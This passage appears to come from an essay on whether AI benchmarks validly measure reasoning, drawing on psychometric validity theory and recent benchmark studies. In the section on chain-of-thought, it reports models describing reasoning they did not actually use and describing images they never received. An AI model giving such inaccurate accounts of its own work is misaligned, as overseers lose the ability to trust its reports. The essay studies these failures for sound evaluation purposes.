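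One researcher edited 600 items, and the other labelled them without seeing the old or new labels (kappa 0.78 and 0.76 for the two halves). RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had learned from the original data, including its shortcuts. If it had ignored the premise, it would have kept giving the old answers, but it was right on about 73 percent of the edited SNLI items. Its accuracy was only 42 percent when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the old cues may still have influenced it on those items.

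The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that every model avoids shortcuts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. A model can also take a shortcut that uses the whole input, as BERT did on HANS by relying on word overlap between the two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger accept this and treat use of the full input as necessary but not sufficient for real inference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a more targeted edit, which moves a single suspected cue and leaves everything that determines the right answer in place, so if the model's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

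**Rewording** a question removes a familiar phrase but keeps the answer the same. A drop in accuracy is only suggestive, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* points out, because the new wording may be harder. Also testing the model without the image gives stronger evidence. *SurgCheck* (2026) ran both tests on a model trained to answer questions about images of surgery. On questions about what action was taking place, the model scored 79.4 with the image, 72.6 without it, and 29.7 with the image but less revealing wording. Harder wording might explain the last score, but not why removing the image made so little difference. The model evidently got most of its answers to these questions from the text.

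**Inspecting the solution** can show whether a model's success on partial input is a fault. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that models given only the answer options of multiple-choice questions beat the majority baseline significantly in 11 of 12 cases. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning that newer models wrote when given only the options, and found that the models sometimes worked out the missing question. That takes some knowledge of the subject, so it is less worrying than choosing the longest option, though it would still be a fault in a test of reading comprehension.

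A model's written reasoning can also show that it reached a correct answer by a bad method. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied mathematics problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered correctly after taking an illogical step that it didn't acknowledge. When the model tried these problems again, 17 of 26 new solutions contained such a step. Five of those 17 still ended in the right answer, so a grader that checks only final answers would mark them correct.

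Reasoning that looks sound is weaker evidence, because a model may not have used the method it describes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Measurements inside the model showed that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Similarly, the models in Asadi and colleagues' tests justified their answers with detailed descriptions of images they had never received.

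## From answerable questions to a claim about capability

Different abilities or habits can produce the same correct answers. Psychologists faced this problem when testing people long before AI benchmarks existed, and they developed the theory of test validity in response.

### From four kinds of validity to one argument

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish four kinds of validity:

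- **Predictive:** scores correlate with an outcome that researchers measure later.
- **Concurrent:** scores correlate with an outcome measured at about the same time.
- **Content:** the items are a sample of the tasks that the tester cares about.
- **Construct:** scores reflect an attribute that no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines.

Predictive validity is enough for an employer who asks applicants to manipulate blocks, because the employer only cares whether the test predicts good work. A test of reasoning needs construct validity, because people use "reasoning" to mean more than success on any particular list of problems.

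Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. But ambitious students might sweat too, so the test could be measuring academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones, because scores on a test of ambition should correlate with class and career aims.

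This method works only if people agree on what the construct should be related to. Cronbach and Meehl call these relationships a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects the construct to other constructs and to observable things. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. The same will happen to two people who disagree about whether recalling a memorised method counts as reasoning.

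In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on test scores. According to Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), Messick also complained that testers accepted this principle but then relied on one or two kinds of evidence.

Kane blames a lack of guidance about which evidence to collect. Testers who hear only that more evidence is better will collect whatever is easiest. Kane recommends writing down every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion, then looking for evidence on the most doubtful ones.

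By this standard, many benchmark makers work on the wrong part of the argument. A third round of checking slightly improves an answer key that is already sound, but it doesn't support the assumption that the questions require reasoning. Kane gives three reasons why test researchers have preferred to study reliability: the mathematics is rigorous, the test data are sufficient, and validity requires subjective judgement. All three could also apply to AI researchers.

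### Kane's four steps

In its later form, Kane's approach divides the argument into four steps. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide, calls them scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications, the last of which covers how people use the score. Applied to an AI benchmark, they look like this:

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence it needs | What human verification adds |
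|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks separate right answers from wrong ones | Correct keys, clear wording, accurate grading | Most of the evidence |
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on other questions of the same kind | A sampling plan, enough questions, repeated runs, new questions | Some, if checkers also judge whether each question belongs |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects an ability that the model also has outside the test | Correlations with other tests, results on real work | Very little |
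| Use | A decision based on the score is a good one | The cost of errors, the results of acting on the score | None |

Agreement between annotators contributes to the first two steps. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the selection and training of raters under scoring, but puts agreement between raters under generalisation, because a score should not depend on who did the rating.

### Why reliability limits validity but does not supply it

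An unreliable test cannot be very valid, because random variation doesn't predict anything. Suppose 64 percent of the variation in models' scores would persist if researchers repeated the test, and the rest is random. The scores' correlation with any outside measure can then be at most √0.64, or 0.8. If only 25 percent would persist, the limit is 0.5.

A perfectly reliable test can correlate with reasoning at up to 1, but the actual correlation may still be 0, as the ferry program's unvarying perfect score illustrates.

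Cronbach and Meehl point out that making a test more consistent can make it less valid. A set of 500 ferry questions is more consistent than a mixture of proofs, puzzles and experimental designs, since a model that can answer one ferry question can probably answer the others. But the mixture covers much more of what people mean by reasoning.

High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. Five experts may agree on every answer, but rewording the questions may still change a model's score by several points.

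### Testing a claim of expert-level reasoning

If a model correctly answers 180 of the 200 science questions in an expert-verified benchmark, someone might claim that it reasons at expert level because it scored 90 percent.

**Scoring** is the step that expert verification supports. If experts answered every question without seeing the key, and a later audit found few faults, it is reasonable to believe that the model got about 90 percent right. Most of the dispute over Humanity's Last Exam, including its makers' defence of the questions, is about this step.

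**Generalisation** requires evidence that these 200 questions represent the field. If they were a random sample from all suitable questions, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. But question writers usually choose their own topics. Suppose 160 of the questions are about organic chemistry, where the model scores 95 percent, and it scores 70 percent on the other 40. Its overall score is 90 percent. If organic chemistry is only a quarter of the field that the claim covers, a representative test would give

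> 0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 70 = 76 percent

To notice the imbalance, someone has to compare the whole set with a description of the field.

Less obvious features of the questions can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. Newly written questions are a useful check. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had contaminated their training data.

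**Extrapolation** is the step from a claim about answering questions to a claim about reasoning. If the benchmark measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests, preferably ones in a different format (convergent evidence). Their scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of something else, such as recalling scientific facts (discriminant evidence).

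Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate this roughly. If a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. By the same calculation, if reasoning is independent of knowledge and a science benchmark correlates 0.90 with a test of factual recall, at least 81 percent of the benchmark's reliable variation would come from something other than reasoning.

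That condition is debatable, since expert reasoning surely depends on knowledge. Correlations between benchmarks are also hard to interpret because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. It would be more informative to compare models that recall facts equally well and check whether the benchmark still separates those that do well on other reasoning tests from those that don't. Experiments designed to detect shortcuts provide further evidence for this step.

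The claim also needs evidence from outside the test. Researchers could give several models real scientific work, such as interpreting unpublished laboratory data, and have experts judge the results without knowing their source. If models with higher benchmark scores do no better, the benchmark is a poor guide to that work. Calling a model "expert level" would also require experts to do the same work, because a human baseline on the benchmark compares people and models only on its questions.

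Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, recall that high scores on the US medical licensing exam led many people to infer that models could match clinical reasoning. The exam's questions are multiple choice, whereas doctors have to make sense of a whole case. In 2025 other researchers tested models on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and leading models again did well. The earlier inference may therefore have been correct, but the exam scores alone were not enough evidence for it.

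Whether a model is accurate enough to **use** depends on what someone plans to do with it. One wrong answer in ten is tolerable for a scientist who asks it for ideas, but not for a hospital that lets it set doses. Judging this requires evidence of how much harm the errors would do and how often the people involved would catch them.

### How often benchmark makers provide such evidence

Bean and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in 445 benchmarks published at six leading machine learning and language research conferences, mostly in recent years and none after 2024. Their 29 expert reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its items, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

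| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or behaviour it measured | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Chose items only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
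| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. A definition still helps in those cases because readers can see which meaning the benchmark's makers chose. Most of the benchmarks (61.2 percent) measured a combination of abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend testing each ability separately where possible, since a single score can't show which one a model lacks.

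The 53.4 percent figure is based on a looser standard than it appears to be, because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. That is a reason to expect validity, but it doesn't test it.

Two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the papers in the review, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524. Other reviewers could therefore reach different judgements on questions such as whether a definition is contested. Disagreement of this size could noticeably change the 53.4 percent figure, but it probably couldn't turn the 16 percent of papers with statistical comparisons into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

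### Whether the items match the name

A benchmark's name is often the only description readers see. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchBrowser* that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haikus. Their search tool helps people see what a benchmark covers. A user describes an ability in ordinary words, and a language model writes several questions that would test it. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 sets of benchmarks, and a second model call removes those that are clearly off topic.

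Diddee and colleagues found far fewer relevant items when they searched for programming in Go than when they searched for programming in Python. A high score for "programming" may therefore mostly reflect skill in Python.

They also found that benchmarks with apparently similar content can rank models very differently. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism were nearly the worst on related items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of a text. Someone choosing a model for questions about Hinduism would pick a different one depending on which items they used. The reversal doesn't show which set is better, and the difference in format may explain some of it.

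The tool is better at showing that relevant items exist than that they don't. An AI judge rated 89 percent of the top 20 results for broad topics as at least partly relevant, but only 56 percent for specific applications. In a test with known answers, the top 20 included about 42 percent of each topic's items. Diddee and colleagues consider this a low estimate because many topics overlap. Even so, someone who finds no haikus should look through the benchmark before concluding that it has none.

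### Matching the claim to the checks

Benchmark makers can ask human checkers about more than correctness. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It tests for 11 kinds of harm to learning, such as giving a student the full solution when a hint would be enough. The items are messages from imaginary students, designed to elicit these mistakes.

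Hazra and colleagues had undergraduates in each subject judge whether each item was scientifically sound, realistic and suitable in scope. Doctoral students with teaching experience then judged whether the item tested the kind of harm its makers had assigned it to.

| | Well formed | Fits its category |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Six undergraduates | Three doctoral students |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.82 | 0.74 |
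| Items accepted after disagreements were settled | 93.4% | 87.1% |

An item can pass one check and fail the other. In one example, a student tells the tutor, "I'm bored, can we talk about something else?" A real student might well write this, but the makers had assigned it to the category for loss of motivation, and it fits better under irrelevant requests. A check for clarity and correctness would not have moved it, and each model's motivation score would have partly measured how the model handles irrelevant requests.

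Of 1,500 items, 57 passed the first check but failed the second because they did not fit their category. Hazra and colleagues removed 21 of these and kept the other 36 with a warning that they overlap with another category. The second check was less thorough than the first, because most items were judged by only one doctoral student and a second person reviewed about 30 percent. Both checks covered roughly a quarter of the benchmark's 5,955 items, so some of the unchecked items are probably in the wrong category too.

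The second check supports content validity: experts agree that the items are about the harms in question. It doesn't show that students learn less from a tutor that fails the test. Results in one format also may not carry over to another. For harms to the relationship between student and tutor, such as excessive trust, the average failure rate was 17.7 percent when the student sent one message and 77.8 percent in longer conversations. Those conversations were designed to put increasing pressure on the tutor, so the second figure may not describe ordinary lessons either.

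BusinessCaseBench has 615 questions from 238 business school cases in 18 disciplines. Many of the questions have no single right answer, so Patel and colleagues turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and an AI model identifies which points an answer covers. To test this grading, three people with business school grading experience each wrote their own checklist and marked a model's answer before seeing the automatic version.

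The results cover only ten questions that all three people graded. The correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.54. Even if all 30 human scores were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.75. Automatic and human scores were within ten points of each other 40 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for pairs of human scores. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of grading such answers.

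Patel and colleagues claim that the questions and solutions passed human screening, that the graders found the automatic scoring acceptable, and that automatic scores tend to rise and fall with human ones. They call this a "narrower claim" and say these results don't establish exact agreement with human scores. They conclude that the benchmark is suitable for tracking relative progress, but warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready to work in an organisation.

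The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, however. It says leading models already perform the skills of business analysis "at a high level", which is a claim about absolute performance that the narrower claim doesn't cover. The automatic grader gave scores 6.4 points higher on average than the human graders did. That matters little for comparing two models but directly affects how good either one looks. The scoring rule matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 88.4 percent of the checklist points but gave a complete answer to only 49.6 percent of the questions.

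Patel and colleagues found that models scored 85.9 percent on finance cases about real companies and 70.9 percent on those about fictional ones. In most other disciplines, the difference was small or reversed. They suspect that the models had read about the real companies in training. If so, some of the finance score reflects knowledge of particular firms rather than the ability to analyse an unfamiliar one. Human graders could not have found this by marking answers, because an answer that draws on outside knowledge can still cover every point on the checklist.

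### Objections to asking for more evidence

Some researchers would avoid the problem by letting the benchmark define the skill. On this view, "reasoning" in a paper means whatever produces a high score on the benchmark's questions, so nothing further needs validating. This approach is sound when the test is a sample of the work itself. For example, a company that needs bugs fixed in its own code can test models on a fair sample of those bugs and limit its claims to how well they fix such bugs.

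The definition causes problems when the word being defined already has a familiar meaning. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a researcher who defines hunger as the time since an animal last ate. That definition fails if the researcher is interested in the body's need for food, because an animal that has been running needs more than one that has been resting. Similarly, readers who learn that a model is good at reasoning will expect it to handle problems unlike those in the benchmark. The benchmark's makers can keep their definition if they give up that implication and accept that two benchmarks with the same name may define different skills, as the conflicting rankings in BenchBrowser suggest.

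A more practical objection is that only prediction matters. The employer with the blocks doesn't need to know what the test measures, and a hospital that knows a benchmark predicts good diagnoses may not need a theory of clinical reasoning. The psychologist Anne Anastasi went further and called any claim beyond a test's specific outcome "pure speculation".

For a fixed use with a measurable outcome, this is largely right. But someone must measure the outcome, and a panel that confirms the answer keys hasn't done that. People also want to use models for work that nobody has tested yet, where no correlation is available. To tell whether that work is similar in the ways that matter, they need some idea of why the benchmark predicted success elsewhere.

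A prediction can also stop working once developers train for the test. Cronbach and Meehl cite the argument that a test still measures something useful if coaching raises a pupil's performance at school along with the test score, but is a poor measure of intellectual ability if coaching raises only the score. A correlation from last year's models can't show which kind of improvement this year's training produced.

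The outcomes used to check a benchmark can be poor measures too. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because they agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but psychologists later trusted the tests more than the teachers. An expert's rating of a model's work needs as much scrutiny as the benchmark, because fluent writing may impress the expert.

The last objection is that a theory made for people may not apply to machines. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute of people. A person who passes a difficult chemistry exam can usually also read a graph and notice an absurd result, because human abilities tend to develop together. Models may combine abilities in unfamiliar ways, and "reasoning" may not be a single trait in them. The statistics are also weaker, because thirty models from five companies share methods and training data and so provide much less independent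 evidence than thirty people would.

These differences are good reasons not to apply the findings of human testing to models. An exam that predicts how well doctors practise may not predict how well a model would. Separate evidence about models is therefore more necessary, but Kane's method still applies, because researchers can write down an argument's assumptions and test the weakest ones whether or not the test-taker is human. Cronbach and Meehl used the same logic for temperature. People trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with one another, fitted regular physical laws and eventually had a theory behind them. If "reasoning" turns out not to be one trait in models, this method should reveal it, because tests of "reasoning" will fail to correlate. Researchers would then have to replace the word with narrower ones that the evidence supports.
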